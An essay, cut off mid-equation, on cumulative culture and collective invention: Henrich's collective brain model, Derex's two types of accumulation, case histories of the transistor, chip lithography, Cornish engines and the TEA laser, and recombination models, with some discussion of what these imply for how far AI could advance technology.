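# Cumulative technological progress as collective intelligence, and what it implies for advanced AI

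## What it means to call technological progress a collective achievement

Nearly every manufactured object depends on more knowledge than any one person has. People inherit tools and methods, change them a little and pass them on, and after enough generations the results exceed what any of them could have worked out alone. Researchers study this process mainly in the field of cultural evolution, which draws on anthropology, psychology and population biology. People now also cite the field's findings in arguments about how far and how fast advanced artificial intelligence could carry technology forward.

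The usual example is an ordinary pencil, whose parts Leonard Read traced to their sources in *I, Pencil* (1958). The cedar grew in Oregon and Northern California, the graphite came from Ceylon, the clay from Mississippi and one of the waxes from Mexico. The eraser contained Italian pumice and a rubbery substance made from rapeseed oil and sulfur chloride. Harvesting the cedar required saws and rope, making the saws required steel, and the sawmill's electricity came from a dam. Read concluded that nobody knows how to make a pencil, not even the president of the pencil company, and that millions of people help make each one.

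In his 1958 essay "I, Pencil", Leonard Read counts millions of people as contributors to a single pencil. That total is generous because it includes the people who grew the loggers' coffee. Read defends counting them, but coffee growing has little to do with how a pencil works. Even without them, the knowledge needed to make a pencil is spread across miners, chemists and toolmakers. Read, who founded the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, used the example to show that all these people cooperate through trade with nobody in charge. His lesson concerns people alive at the same time, but the pencil makers of 1958 also depended on earlier generations. They could not have made their pencils if they had first needed to rediscover brass, which they used to attach the eraser.

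That inherited part is cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that people improve over generations until no individual could have invented them alone. The psychologist Michael Tomasello and colleagues introduced the term in 1993 to explain why human traditions grow more complex while those of other animals do not appear to. Derex (2026), in *Cumulative Culture*, finds the underlying observation as early as 1714, in Bernard Mandeville's writing. Cumulative culture requires social learning, which means learning from other people or their products rather than by one's own trial and error. It also requires people to keep improvements, so that later learners start from them. Researchers call this the ratchet effect, after the toothed wheel that turns only one way. The metaphor is slightly inaccurate, since groups do sometimes lose skills.

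Much of what passes from person to person is tacit knowledge, which people have not written down and often cannot. An experienced logger can judge which way a cedar will fall, but would struggle to explain that judgement fully in a manual. Collective intelligence is a wider idea than cumulative culture. It is the ability of a group to solve problems that its members could not solve alone. A search party can show it in an afternoon without passing anything on, whereas cumulative culture builds on the work of many people, most of whom never meet.

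### The collective brain hypothesis

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, build on these observations to argue that inventions come from a population of connected learners, which they call a collective brain. An invention, they argue, no more depends on a particular genius than a thought depends on a particular neuron. They reject the account children learn at school, in which Edison invented the light bulb and Gutenberg the printing press. In their account, new technologies come from lucky accidents, small improvements, and recombination, which means joining existing technologies to make a new one. The people we remember as inventors happened to encounter separate ideas that could be combined.

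Three factors then set the pace of innovation. One is how many people are connected (they call it sociality), another is how faithfully people copy (transmission fidelity), and the last is how much the copies vary (transmission variance). The reasoning comes from a model that Henrich published in 2004. Suppose that *N* learners all try to copy the most skilled person they can observe. Copying is hard, so most of them end up worse than their model. Let *α* be how far the most common result falls short of the model's skill, and *β* how widely the results spread. A few learners overshoot, through luck or insight, and the best of them becomes the model for the next generation. If the results follow the distribution that Henrich assumed (a lopsided bell curve, the Gumbel distribution), the average skill of the group changes in each generation by

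*β* (ln *N* + 0.577) − *α*

Skill rises when the first term is larger than the second and decays when it is smaller. To break even, the group needs about 83 learners if the typical shortfall is five times the spread, and about 227 if it is six times. A modest loss of fidelity therefore nearly triples the number of learners needed, because the benefit of a larger population grows only logarithmically. Variance helps even though most deviations are mistakes, since the next generation ignores the mistakes and copies the rare success. Harder skills have larger shortfalls, so a group of a given size can sustain skills only up to some level of difficulty.

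The model depends heavily on two assumptions, that learners can tell who is best and that they have access to that person. *N* is therefore the number of people within a learner's reach, which can be far smaller than the population. Archaeologists and anthropologists dispute how well the toolkits of real societies follow the model.

More of each factor does not always help. Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues (2022), in *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, point out that very dense connections can lead everyone to conform to the same answer, and that very faithful copying also reduces variety. They use a simple model to show that variety has a drawback too. Each person can hold an amount of knowledge *b*, and there are *M* fields to learn. Someone who learns one field reaches skill *b* in it but shares no knowledge with specialists in other fields. Someone who learns every field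 can talk to anybody but reaches only *b*/*M* in each. Larger populations can support more specialisation, which is why a small town has a general physician and New York has doctors who treat one part of the kidney.

The evidence in the 2016 paper is uneven. Muthukrishna and Henrich support the role of accident with examples such as penicillin, Velcro and the microwave oven, but they say they know of no systematic comparison. A list of lucky inventions cannot show what share of all inventions were lucky. Another objection is that millions of people lived in the Europe of Newton and Leibniz, yet only those two arrived at calculus. Muthukrishna and Henrich reply that ability is itself largely a product of the collective brain, through schooling and exposure to ideas, and that measured intelligence correlates only weakly with creativity (about 0.20). This is a good reason to think that people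 like Newton depend on their society, but it doesn't show how much a society gains from having them. Singh, Acerbi and Derex, who work in the same field, argue in *Beyond social learning* that the emphasis on social learning has distracted scholars from the many other mechanisms that drive cultural change.

### Refining a device and harnessing a new phenomenon

Some kinds of accumulation do not require a large society, or even a human one. Sasaki and Biro released pairs of homing pigeons and repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird in each pair with a naive one. Over these artificial generations, the routes became more efficient, and the changing pairs outperformed pairs that stayed together. But the best possible route home is a straight line, so improvement stops once the birds find it.

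Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, uses this case to distinguish two processes that earlier writers had mostly treated as one. Derex defines a natural phenomenon as a feature of the world with a reliable effect that people can use. For example, hard, sharp edges cut softer materials, and rolling reduces friction. In Type I accumulation, people refine a device that relies on phenomena they already exploit, while in Type II they begin to exploit another phenomenon.

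The spear-thrower and the bow illustrate the difference. Both are long-range weapons that use leverage to hurl a projectile faster than an arm could. A hunter can keep adjusting the spear-thrower until further changes no longer improve it. But the bow also uses the capacity of bent wood to store energy and release it suddenly, which a hunter can't get by improving the spear-thrower as a lever.

Derex expects the two processes to alternate. Chimpanzees bite branches into crude spears. If they had reason to want sharper ones, better biting would help for a while, but biting crushes and dampens the fibres, which limits how sharp the tip can get, however skilled the biter. A stone flake would remove that limit because it cuts the fibres and leaves them dry and stiff. A very sharp tip would then tend to break, and the next advance would have to come from a different technique, such as hardening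 the wood in a fire.

The distinction also helps with a weakness in the definition of cumulative culture. *Cumulative culture in nonhumans*, a paper on Japanese monkeys, objects that nobody can verify that a tool is beyond what any individual could invent, since nobody can prove the absence of an ability. The objection is sound, but whether a device depends on earlier devices is easier to check. In Derex's view, one individual could in principle achieve anything that Type I accumulation produces, just as a lone pigeon could, with luck, fly the straight line on its first day. By contrast, Derex argues that a person with no relevant traditions has effectively no chance of making a bow, because the work takes a lot of time and effort and none of it is worth doing for somebody who doesn't know what a bow is for.

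Aboriginal Australians, for example, had spear-throwers but no bows, spring traps or string instruments, and Muthukrishna and Henrich infer that nobody there discovered stored elastic energy. Derex repeats the inference, but another passage in the same paper suggests a better description. Anyone who plays with a green branch can discover that it springs back, but the observation has no use until someone combines it with other working principles, and perhaps nobody in Australia did.

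Derex calls Type II accumulation inherently collective, mainly because individuals have limited time to learn. Every phenomenon people harness adds to what the next generation must master. Theoretical models suggest that learners could eventually spend their whole lives catching up, and progress would stall. Populations avoid this by dividing the knowledge among more people. Derex cites a study by Tinits and Sobchuk of Hollywood film crews, which grew from about eight people per film in the 1910s to about 604 in the 2000s, while the number of distinct jobs rose from about seven to about 283. This is a strong argument that people need one another, but it depends on how long people live and how quickly they learn. A learner without those limits might not need to divide the work.

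### Three claims that are easy to run together

Writers on AI have long imagined such learners. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) considered a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called the resulting rapid rise in machine ability an intelligence explosion.

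The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. Existing systems include today's companies, states and scientific communities, so present-day humanity does not qualify, though Bostrom allows that it might come close by the standards of the Pleistocene. The economist Brad DeLong, in *What Is Man That Thou Art Mindful of Him?* (2025), holds that humanity's collective brain is already a superintelligence, and much of the disagreement is about which baseline to compare it with.

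The implications of the history of technology for such prospects depend on which of three claims one takes from it. The historical claim is that many people built complex technologies over a long time. The social claim is that such progress requires many interacting minds and the institutions that link them. The human claim is that those minds and institutions must be human. The human claim implies the social claim, and the social claim implies the historical one, but neither implication holds in reverse.

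The fact that technological progress has been collective doesn't prove that it has to be, just as centuries of crossing the Atlantic only by ship didn't prove that the crossing required one. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, contains an argument that a single intelligence of comparable power that simply ran faster should do at least as well as a group, because a group thinks in parallel and has to spend effort on communication. Groups do bring varied knowledge and approaches, but a fast mind could try varied approaches one after another.

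A defender of the social claim can answer that a group supplies more than variety. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart*, credit political, legal and scientific institutions with turning "mindless mobs into wise crowds", partly by constraining how people think. If independent critics catch errors that a mind cannot catch in itself, extra speed is no substitute for them. So the disagreement is over whether one mind can do for itself what a referee or a rival does for a scientist. The historical record alone cannot settle this, because it contains no minds of the kind Good imagined.

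The social claim does not imply the human one. Nothing in Henrich's model requires the *N* learners to be people. Computer programs can copy one another almost perfectly, which would make *α* very small, and their operators can raise *N* by running more of them. *β* is more doubtful, since identical programs may well have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. But that is a question about how to build a good population of AI systems, and someone who accepts the social claim could still expect such a population to meet its conditions. The human claim needs a further premise, for instance that some tacit knowledge passes only between people who work side by side, or that only human institutions can settle which results deserve trust.

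Present AI systems learn from text written by a great many people, so a system that makes a discovery on its own still builds on knowledge that people had already accumulated. Its success is therefore compatible with the claim that technological progress is collective. A single system that kept putting new phenomena to use long after it had exhausted what it inherited would be harder to reconcile with that claim.

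## How single technologies were built up: case histories

A modern processor contains tens of billions of transistors, which are electrical switches made in a single piece of silicon. Several of the people whose work made this possible were trying to do something else, such as explain why metals conduct, detect aircraft or make printing plates. Historians have documented well how their work passed from one to another, so the chip is a good case for checking the historical claim in detail.

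### From quantum theory to the transistor

In 1928 Felix Bloch, a student of Werner Heisenberg in Leipzig, worked out how electrons move through the regular lattice of a crystal. Quantum mechanics restricts them to certain bands of energy, with gaps in between. Three years later Alan Wilson, a Cambridge physicist visiting Leipzig, used these gaps to explain why some solids conduct electricity and others don't. A solid insulates if electrons completely fill one band and the gap to the next is wide. If the gap is narrow, or if impurities add a few electrons or take a few away, the solid conducts weakly, and physicists call it a semiconductor. Anyone who could control the impurities could therefore control how well the material conducted.

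The theory reached American industry through teachers and their students. Eugene Wigner, who had moved from Berlin to Princeton, supervised John Bardeen. John Slater, who had spent time in Leipzig, taught solid-state physics at MIT, where William Shockley earned his doctorate. Both students joined Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of AT&T, which wanted something more reliable than vacuum tubes and mechanical relays.

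Wilson's theory described crystals far purer than any that existed. In 1931 the physicist Wolfgang Pauli advised a colleague to stay away from semiconductors because they were a filthy mess. Metallurgists later purified them. In 1940 Russell Ohl at Bell Labs noticed that one piece of silicon produced a surprisingly high voltage under a lamp. The metallurgists Jack Scaff and Henry Theuerer traced this to impurities that had separated as the ingot froze, so that one end had spare electrons and the other had too few. The boundary between two such regions, the p-n junction, became the working part of most later devices. Wartime money then funded purer materials, because radar receivers needed crystal detectors for wavelengths that vacuum tubes handled badly. DuPont supplied purer silicon. A group at Purdue University under Karl Lark-Horovitz worked on germanium, which is easier to handle because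 it melts at 938 °C, compared with 1,414 °C for silicon.

Shockley first planned to make a transistor by controlling the current in a semiconductor with an external electric field. Julius Lilienfeld had patented a similar idea in the 1920s. Shockley's version didn't work, and Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were shielding the interior from the field. While studying this, Bardeen and the experimenter Walter Brattain pressed two gold contacts, about a twentieth of a millimetre apart, onto a slab of germanium. In December 1947 they found that a small current through one contact controlled a larger current through the other.

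Shockley then designed a transistor that worked through junctions inside the crystal. It required large, regular crystals, which the chemist Gordon Teal grew by a method that the Polish metallurgist Jan Czochralski had published in 1918. William Pfann, also at Bell Labs, then purified germanium to about one foreign atom in ten billion. In his method, a heater moves slowly along an ingot and melts a narrow zone. Most impurities stay in the liquid, so each pass sweeps more of them to the end. Molten silicon picks up impurities from its container, so Theuerer melted a zone in a free-standing rod and let surface tension hold the liquid in place.

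AT&T was facing an antitrust suit, so it had reason to look generous. It charged $25,000 for a licence, and in April 1952 it spent more than a week teaching the staff of about 40 companies how to make transistors. One of those companies, Texas Instruments, hired Teal and sold the first commercial silicon transistors in 1954.

### From the transistor to the chip

Chemists supplied the next two pieces. Calvin Fuller at Bell Labs heated silicon in a vapour of the desired impurity, and the atoms seeped in to a depth that depended on temperature and time. This process, diffusion, gave junctions accurate to about a thousandth of a millimetre, but the atoms entered the whole surface. In 1955 Carl Frosch and Lincoln Derick accidentally let steam into a diffusion furnace, and the silicon came out covered in a glassy layer of oxide. They found the oxide kept out boron and phosphorus, two of the most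 useful impurities. They could then choose where the atoms went by etching windows in the oxide. Germanium's oxide dissolves in water, which is one reason the industry moved to silicon.

By then, Shockley had left to start a company in California, where he circulated a draft of Frosch and Derick's paper to his staff. Eight of them walked out in 1957 and founded Fairchild Semiconductor. Fairchild's early transistors had exposed junctions, and a loose speck of metal could short-circuit them. Engineers normally stripped off the oxide after diffusion because they thought it was dirty. Jean Hoerni, a Swiss physicist and one of the eight, left it on, so the junctions formed underneath and stayed covered. He had a working device by March 1959.

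This planar process also left a flat, insulated surface. Hoerni's colleague Robert Noyce realised that metal lines could run across it and connect several transistors in the same piece of silicon. Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments had built an integrated circuit the year before, but he joined its parts with fine gold wires, a method that could not have scaled to thousands of components.

The technique for drawing the patterns came from printing. In photolithography, a manufacturer coats the wafer with a resist, a film that becomes more or less soluble where light strikes it. The manufacturer then shines light through a patterned mask, a solvent removes the more soluble parts of the film, and acid etches the oxide where the film is gone. Kodak already sold such resists for printing plates. Jules Andrus at Bell Labs tried photographic patterning on semiconductors in the mid-1950s, as did Jay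 Lathrop and James Nall at a US Army fuze laboratory. Lathrop then moved to Texas Instruments and Nall to Fairchild, where Noyce and Jay Last had built an early exposure camera with lenses meant for 16-millimetre film.

Optics sets a limit on how finely this can be done. The narrowest line in a repeating pattern is about

*k* × *λ* / *NA*

where *λ* is the wavelength of the light, *NA* measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and *k* depends on the process but cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best machines using ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres have an *NA* of 1.35, which puts the limit near 36 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so even with an *NA* of only 0.33 the limit drops to about 10.

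Hiroo Kinoshita at the Japanese telephone company NTT projected the first images with light of this general kind in the mid-1980s. Glass and air both absorb it, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Researchers in X-ray optics, including Eberhard Spiller at IBM and Troy Barbee at Stanford, had already learned to make suitable mirrors from dozens of alternating layers, each a few nanometres thick. From 1997 a consortium led by Intel paid American national laboratories to develop the method. The Dutch company ASML joined in 1999 and built the machines, with mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and a light source from Cymer in San Diego. In the source, a carbon dioxide laser from the German firm Trumpf hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. Chipmakers began volume production with these machines in 2019, more than thirty years after Kinoshita's images.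 By then, the research effort behind chip progress had grown enormously.

Most of these steps put a new phenomenon to use, so the chip is largely a case of what Derex calls Type II accumulation. Publication helped spread techniques such as the oxide mask, but they often arrived with a person. Teal, Lathrop, Nall and the eight founders of Fairchild all carried working knowledge from one employer to another.

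### The Cornish pumping engine

Chip companies usually patented their designs and fought over them in court. Mine operators in Cornwall, in the far south-west of England, instead published the details of their steam engines for anyone to copy, and did so for much of the nineteenth century.

Cornish copper and tin mines flooded easily, and the coal for their pumps had to come by sea from Wales. James Watt's engine, patented in 1769, saved fuel by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so that the main cylinder stayed hot. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton put up 49 pumping engines in Cornwall between 1777 and 1801. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) describes how this business deteriorated. The partners charged a third of the fuel savings each year and used their broad patent to obstruct local engineers who had improvements of their own.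 After the patent expired in 1800, Cornish orders for their engines stopped completely. The mine owners, glad to be free of royalties, neglected the engines they had.

In 1811 a group of mine managers decided to have every engine measured and the results published monthly. They appointed Joel Lean, a respected mine manager, to do it, and *Lean's Engine Reporter* ran until 1904. It listed each engine's dimensions, operating conditions and "duty", the number of pounds of water that it raised by one foot for each bushel of coal. A summary that Lean's family published in 1839 includes these figures:

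| Year | Engines reported | Average duty (millions) | Duty of the best engine (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1813 | 29 | 19.5 | 26.4 |
| 1820 | 46 | 28.7 | 41.3 |
| 1828 | 57 | 37.1 | 76.8 |
| 1835 | 51 | 47.8 | 91.7 |
| 1838 | 61 | 48.7 | 84.2 |

The average therefore rose two and a half times in 25 years. This is more impressive because the average had not risen in the previous twenty years. Seventeen Watt engines in Cornwall already averaged 19.6 million in 1793, according to William Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844). In the late 1790s Watt inspected an engine with a duty of 27 million and declared that nobody could improve it further. By a rough calculation from the heat content of coal, the share of energy that the best engines converted into useful work rose from 2 or 3 percent to 8 or 9 percent.

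Some contemporaries refused to believe the reported figures. In 1838 the engineer G. H. Palmer calculated, from the accepted but mistaken theory of heat, that no steam engine could exceed 44 million. A smaller uncertainty concerns the size of the bushel. Nuvolari (2001) takes a bushel of coal as 84 pounds, while Pole puts the bushel used for the later figures at about 94. If the measure did change, it would account for an increase of about 12 percent, a small part of the reported rise. *The Evolution of Cornish Duties and the Expansion of the Engineering Industry* (Kitsikopoulos 2023) still treats the reports as a good source for measuring performance.

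It is harder to say how much of the rise came from publishing. A Boulton and Watt engine at the Stray Park mine doubled its duty within about three years of the first report, which suggests that scrutiny alone improved the performance of old machines. But in 1812 Richard Trevithick also built the first "Cornish" engine, which admitted steam at high pressure, shut the valve early in the stroke and let the steam expand. Trevithick did not patent it, and much of the later progress came from taking the same principle further. Nuvolari attributes the acceleration to information sharing. The timing fits, but the new design and the new publication arrived almost together, and the figures cannot fully separate their effects.

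The improvements were small and numerous: larger boilers, higher pressures, better pumps and more care to stop heat escaping. Pole found it difficult to say who had made each one, or when and how. The reports were useful because nobody had a theory that could predict how an engine would perform. Engineers had to extrapolate from existing engines, and sixty engines gave them much more evidence than one or two.

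In *Data for engineering design*, Nuvolari explains why people contributed to the reports by pointing to how Cornish mining was organised. Investors typically divided a mine into 64 shares, and many held shares in several mines, so they cared more about the whole district's profits than one mine's and gained from cooperating. Cheaper pumping also raised the value of the remaining ore. Engineers worked for the mines on one-off commissions and competed for reputation, so a good entry in the reports advertised their work. Resentment of Boulton and Watt also encouraged people to contribute.

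Cornish engineers' share of British steam-engine patents fell from 9.38 percent up to 1812 to 0.89 percent from 1813 to 1852, while they were building the most efficient engines in the country. Nuvolari reads this as evidence of an ethos of openness, but the percentages exaggerate the change. The number of Cornish patents fell only from 12 to 9, and the share fell mainly because patenting elsewhere grew about eightfold. The individual cases are more persuasive. When Arthur Woolf returned from London in 1812 with a patented engine and asked for a share of the fuel savings, most mines waited until the patent expired in 1818. Woolf did not patent the important valve he invented in 1823.

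The ethos had a drawback. In 1841 James Sims patented an engine that soon had the second-best duty in the reports, but the mines largely declined to use it because it was patented.

Duty stopped rising after about 1846. Nuvolari describes this as diminishing returns, as one would expect from Derex's account when engineers keep refining a device that relies on the same few phenomena. A recession in Cornish copper mining also meant that fewer new engines were built, so engineers had fewer chances to try changes.

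### Blast furnaces and collective invention

What happened in Cornwall is known as collective invention, after Allen's (1983) *Collective invention*, a study of iron producers in the Cleveland district of north-east England between 1850 and 1875. When a firm's new blast furnace design proved cheaper to run, the firm shared it with competitors through engineering societies, journals and site visits. The next firm to build a furnace took the successful change a little further. Furnaces grew from about 50 feet tall to about 80, and the temperature of the air blown into them rose from roughly 600 to 1,400 degrees Fahrenheit, which saved fuel. The firms spent little on research as such and learned instead from furnaces they were going to build anyway.

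The conditions closely resembled those in Cornwall. Nuvolari summarises them in *Open source software development*: nobody had a theory of how a blast furnace worked; consulting engineers moved from firm to firm and wanted a reputation; and most iron producers owned local ore, or the rights to mine it, which became more valuable as the district's furnaces improved. Allen called this a fourth source of invention, alongside non-profit institutions such as universities, company laboratories and individual inventors.

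Economists found this behaviour puzzling because a firm that teaches its rivals should see prices fall and its profits disappear. In *Diffusing New Technology Without Dissipating Rents*, Bessen and Nuvolari (2019) explain it without relying on local ore or reputation. Suppose an old technology costs 10 per unit to run and a new one costs 6, plus 2 per unit for capital. If firms can expand the new technology only slowly, perhaps because few people know how to build it, some old producers stay in business and the price stays around 10. Each user of the new technology then earns 10 − 6 − 2 = 2 per unit above a normal return. If one of them finds a way to cut the running cost to 5 and tells a rival, the price doesn't change, because the old producers still set it. The inventor and the rival now each earn 3. Sharing costs the inventor nothing, so even a modest benefit makes it worthwhile.

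The model also predicts that sharing should fade once the new technology has replaced the old, because extra output then lowers the price. Bessen and Nuvolari find that it largely did in the three cases they examine (power weaving, Bessemer steel and Cornish engines). Allen speculated that collective invention was "probably the most important source of inventions" under nineteenth-century conditions, but that is a broad claim to base on one district. The later cases show that such sharing was fairly common but often temporary. They do not measure how much of all invention it produced.

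In other places, sharing never took hold. Several people proposed engine reports for the textile districts, and in 1855 the Manchester Steam Users' Association tried to follow Lean's example, but it attracted only a small proportion of engine users. Its rules identified firms by number instead of name, which may have reduced the reward for doing well.

### Copying a laser from published papers

The Cornish and Cleveland engineers could visit each other's machines as well as read about them. *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974), a study in the sociology of science, looks at how much the reading contributes. It follows British physicists trying to copy a new carbon dioxide laser. Raising the gas pressure in such a laser gives more power, but the electric discharge tends to collapse into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this in 1968 by sending very short pulses across the tube instead of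 along it. The laboratory kept the work secret for two years, then announced it and published papers. The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built such a laser or were building one. He interviewed people at all of them and later at five in North America. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited a working laser, telephoned its builders or taken on someone who had worked there. Collins traced twelve such links, four of which involved someone moving between laboratories for an extended period. The adviser also had to have built a laser, and two attempts failed when the adviser had all the details but no working device.

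Part of the reason was concealment. One of the Canadian scientists said that a published article always included enough to prove you had done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Some laboratories answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, which kept information from visitors who didn't know what to ask.

But secrecy doesn't explain everything, because the builders did not know which features mattered. They considered the inductance of one transformer insignificant until an experienced visitor recognised that another group's success depended on it. For another design, the source laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and left the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One British laboratory found this impossible and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British group built a working laser with electrodes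 filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

It may still be possible to build such a device from documents. Collins says that someone might reinvent the laser without reading anything, and notes that one British and one French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version. The early papers were also unusually uninformative. A later article included scale drawings, tool designs and part numbers, and an American laboratory had started building from it when Collins wrote. Even then, the builders first telephoned the article's authors to check the stated tolerances, and the answers led them to change the electrode material.

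The sample is small, and Collins chose a new experimental field partly because he expected tacit knowledge to be easy to see there. The result probably applies best to young technologies that don't yet have instruction manuals and training courses. Collins (2001) describes a similar case, a physical measurement that other laboratories took years to repeat, and attributes at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. By then, researchers had already written about what tacit knowledge implies for intelligent machines.

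### Other routes and fewer people

Case histories are good evidence of which advances depended on others. Lilienfeld had an idea for a transistor two decades before Bell Labs built one, so the idea was not enough without better materials and an understanding of surfaces. The oxide mask would have been little use without diffusion, and the planar process relied on both.

These histories are much weaker evidence that a particular person or route was necessary. In 1948 Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, two German physicists working in Paris, built a germanium transistor without knowing about Bell's. If Bardeen and Brattain had given up, the world would probably have had a transistor within a year or so. But Mataré and Welker had also worked on wartime radar detectors, so their success shows that the inventors were replaceable, but not that the earlier work on germanium was. Extreme ultraviolet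 lithography also had rivals. IBM invested heavily in X-ray lithography and Bell Labs in electron-beam lithography, and nobody can say how far those would have got with the same money and time.

The number of people who worked on a technology doesn't show how many were needed. Several of the British laser groups were solving the same problems without telling one another, and a single group in regular telephone contact with Canada could have avoided much of that duplication. But a single group might also have kept machining its electrodes to unnecessary tolerances and never tried a banister rail. Measuring this trade-off would require changing the number of groups while keeping everything else the same. Among these cases, the comparison between Cornwall and the textile districts comes closest, since both could use high-pressure steam and only Cornwall had a lasting system of reports. But coal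 was much cheaper in the textile districts, so mill owners had less reason to care about efficiency. French factories, which like Cornwall paid a lot for coal, adopted Woolf's engine in the 1820s.

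## Models of technologies built from earlier technologies

In a model, researchers choose every ingredient, so they can remove one and see what changes. They can't do this with history, for example by rerunning the development of the transistor without wartime radar. Several modellers have started from recombination, in which each successful invention becomes a part that later inventors can use.

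### Arthur's theory

In *Does Technology Evolve?* (2009), the economist W. Brian Arthur found that new kinds of technology were combinations of things that people already had or could readily make. For example, computers, lasers and photocopier drums all existed when Gary Starkweather developed the laser printer at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory in the early 1970s. His idea was to have a computer steer a laser beam to paint an image on the drum. Arthur argues that Darwin's account of how species change, through gradual variation and selection, cannot explain the jet engine, which did not arise from variations on the piston engine.

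Arthur adds a second process because combination alone could not turn flint and obsidian into a magnetic resonance scanner. Occasionally, people use existing technologies to capture a newly discovered phenomenon, such as the magnetic behaviour of atomic nuclei, and the device that does this becomes a new building block. This process is close to what Derex calls Type II accumulation.

The claim that technologies are combinations is hard to refute if taken loosely, because anything with parts is a combination of something. Working out how far combination can go, in what order and how fast makes the claim more informative.

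### Wiring circuits at random

Arthur and Polak (2004), in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, used logic circuits to model how new technologies are built from earlier ones. Logic circuits turn inputs of 0s and 1s into outputs of 0s and 1s. A computer can calculate exactly what any such circuit does, so it can check whether a new one is useful. The simulations usually started with a single component, the NAND gate, which outputs a 0 only when both of its inputs are 1.

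At each step, the program randomly wired together up to 12 components from its stock. It then compared the resulting circuit with a list of needs that Arthur and Polak had written in advance. Each need was a truth table, which gives the correct outputs for every possible input, and the needs ranged from simple negation to adding two 8-bit numbers. The program kept a new circuit if it matched a need more closely than existing circuits did, or if it did the same job as an existing circuit with fewer components. The new circuit then joined the stock as a single component and replaced the circuit it improved on wherever that circuit was in use.

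Within 250,000 steps, or about 20 hours of computing, the runs had produced circuits that add two 4-bit numbers, check whether two 4-bit numbers are equal, and compute AND, OR and exclusive-or on eight inputs. No single run produced the whole set. Progress came in bursts. Once a run had found OR, for example, versions with three, four and five inputs soon followed. The order of discovery also varied between runs. In some, implication appeared before negation, which is simpler, and later circuits relied heavily on implication until more efficient parts replaced it.

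The most complicated circuit was an adder for 8-bit numbers, which has 16 inputs and 9 outputs. More than 10^177,554 truth tables have that many inputs and outputs, so a program guessing at random would have had no realistic chance of finding the right one. Arthur and Polak's program took fewer than 64,000 steps, but they had given it a shorter list of needs that they chose as useful for building adders. With the general list, some runs took more than 675,000 steps to reach even a 4-bit adder. *An Experiment in Evolution*, Arthur's account for general readers, reports the 8-bit adder without mentioning the shorter list.

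Arthur and Polak then removed the full adder, which adds two bits and a carried digit, from that list. Without it, the program did not find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. The program also did worse when they replaced the intermediate needs with random truth tables of the same size. When they used random tables as the final goals, it often failed to reach them. So the simulation works when complicated goals are made of repeated simpler patterns and something rewards those patterns along the way.

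A full adder is the repeated unit inside longer adders, so by listing it as a need, Arthur and Polak had supplied part of the design. Nobody specified intermediate steps in this way for the inventors of the chip. Kodak made its light-sensitive resists because printers wanted them for printing plates, and much of the purified germanium was made for military radar. People in a society have many different purposes, and some of what they make helps lead to inventions that none of them had in mind. A single designer with a single goal would have less reason to make such things. However, in the simulation, the longer list of needs led to a broader stock of parts but much slower progress towards any particular need.

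The starting component also made the task easier. NAND gates are enough to build any logic circuit, so the program never needed a new phenomenon and tests only the first half of Arthur's theory. Arthur and Polak say in a note that all technologies ultimately harness phenomena, and that technology "creates itself" only if one sets aside the human activities involved.

*Investigation into Open-Ended Fitness Landscape through Evolutionary Logical Circuits* (Suyama and Sato, 2020) added a minimal society to the simulation. One, two, four or eight agents built circuits in each round, and everything useful went into a common pool that all the agents could draw on in the next round. The agents had 16 needs to meet and at most 100,000 rounds. A lone agent never met all the needs in 20 runs, and pairs did so twice. Groups of four succeeded in 11 of 19 runs, and groups of eight succeeded every time,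 after about 53,000 rounds on average.

Larger groups were faster, but not in proportion to their size. Suyama and Sato compared each group with a lone agent whose results were sped up to match the group's size, and the sped-up agent was ahead on inventions. The same comparison between a group and a single faster mind came up in the argument over Bostrom's book. This result doesn't settle much, because the agents have identical abilities and never discuss or criticise each other's work. Each extra agent adds only another random draw, so a group has none of the advantages that a defender of the social claim would expect. It is less clear why the groups fell behind the sped-up agent instead of matching it.

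### The combinatorial growth equation

Circuits are one narrow kind of technology. Other researchers have dropped the details and simply counted technologies. They build on the biologist Stuart Kauffman's idea of the adjacent possible, which is everything that people could make next from what exists now. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, start from this equation:

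*M*ₜ₊₁ = *M*ₜ + Σ *α*ᵢ C(*M*ₜ, *i*), summed from *i* = 1 to *M*ₜ

Here *M*ₜ is the number of different items (tools, goods or techniques) at time *t*, and C(*M*ₜ, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* of them. Ten items make 45 pairs and 120 triples, while 100 items make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. The weight *α*ᵢ is the share of combinations of *i* items that yield something new and useful in one step. It shrinks as *i* grows, because it is harder to make many parts work together. The term for *i* = 1 covers changes to a single item, such as a better axe.

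A convenient choice is *α*ᵢ = *P* × *a*ⁱ, where *a* is a small number, so that each extra part lowers the chance of success by the same factor. *P* scales the whole rate up or down. With *P* = 1, the sum simplifies to

(1 + *a*)ᴹ − 1

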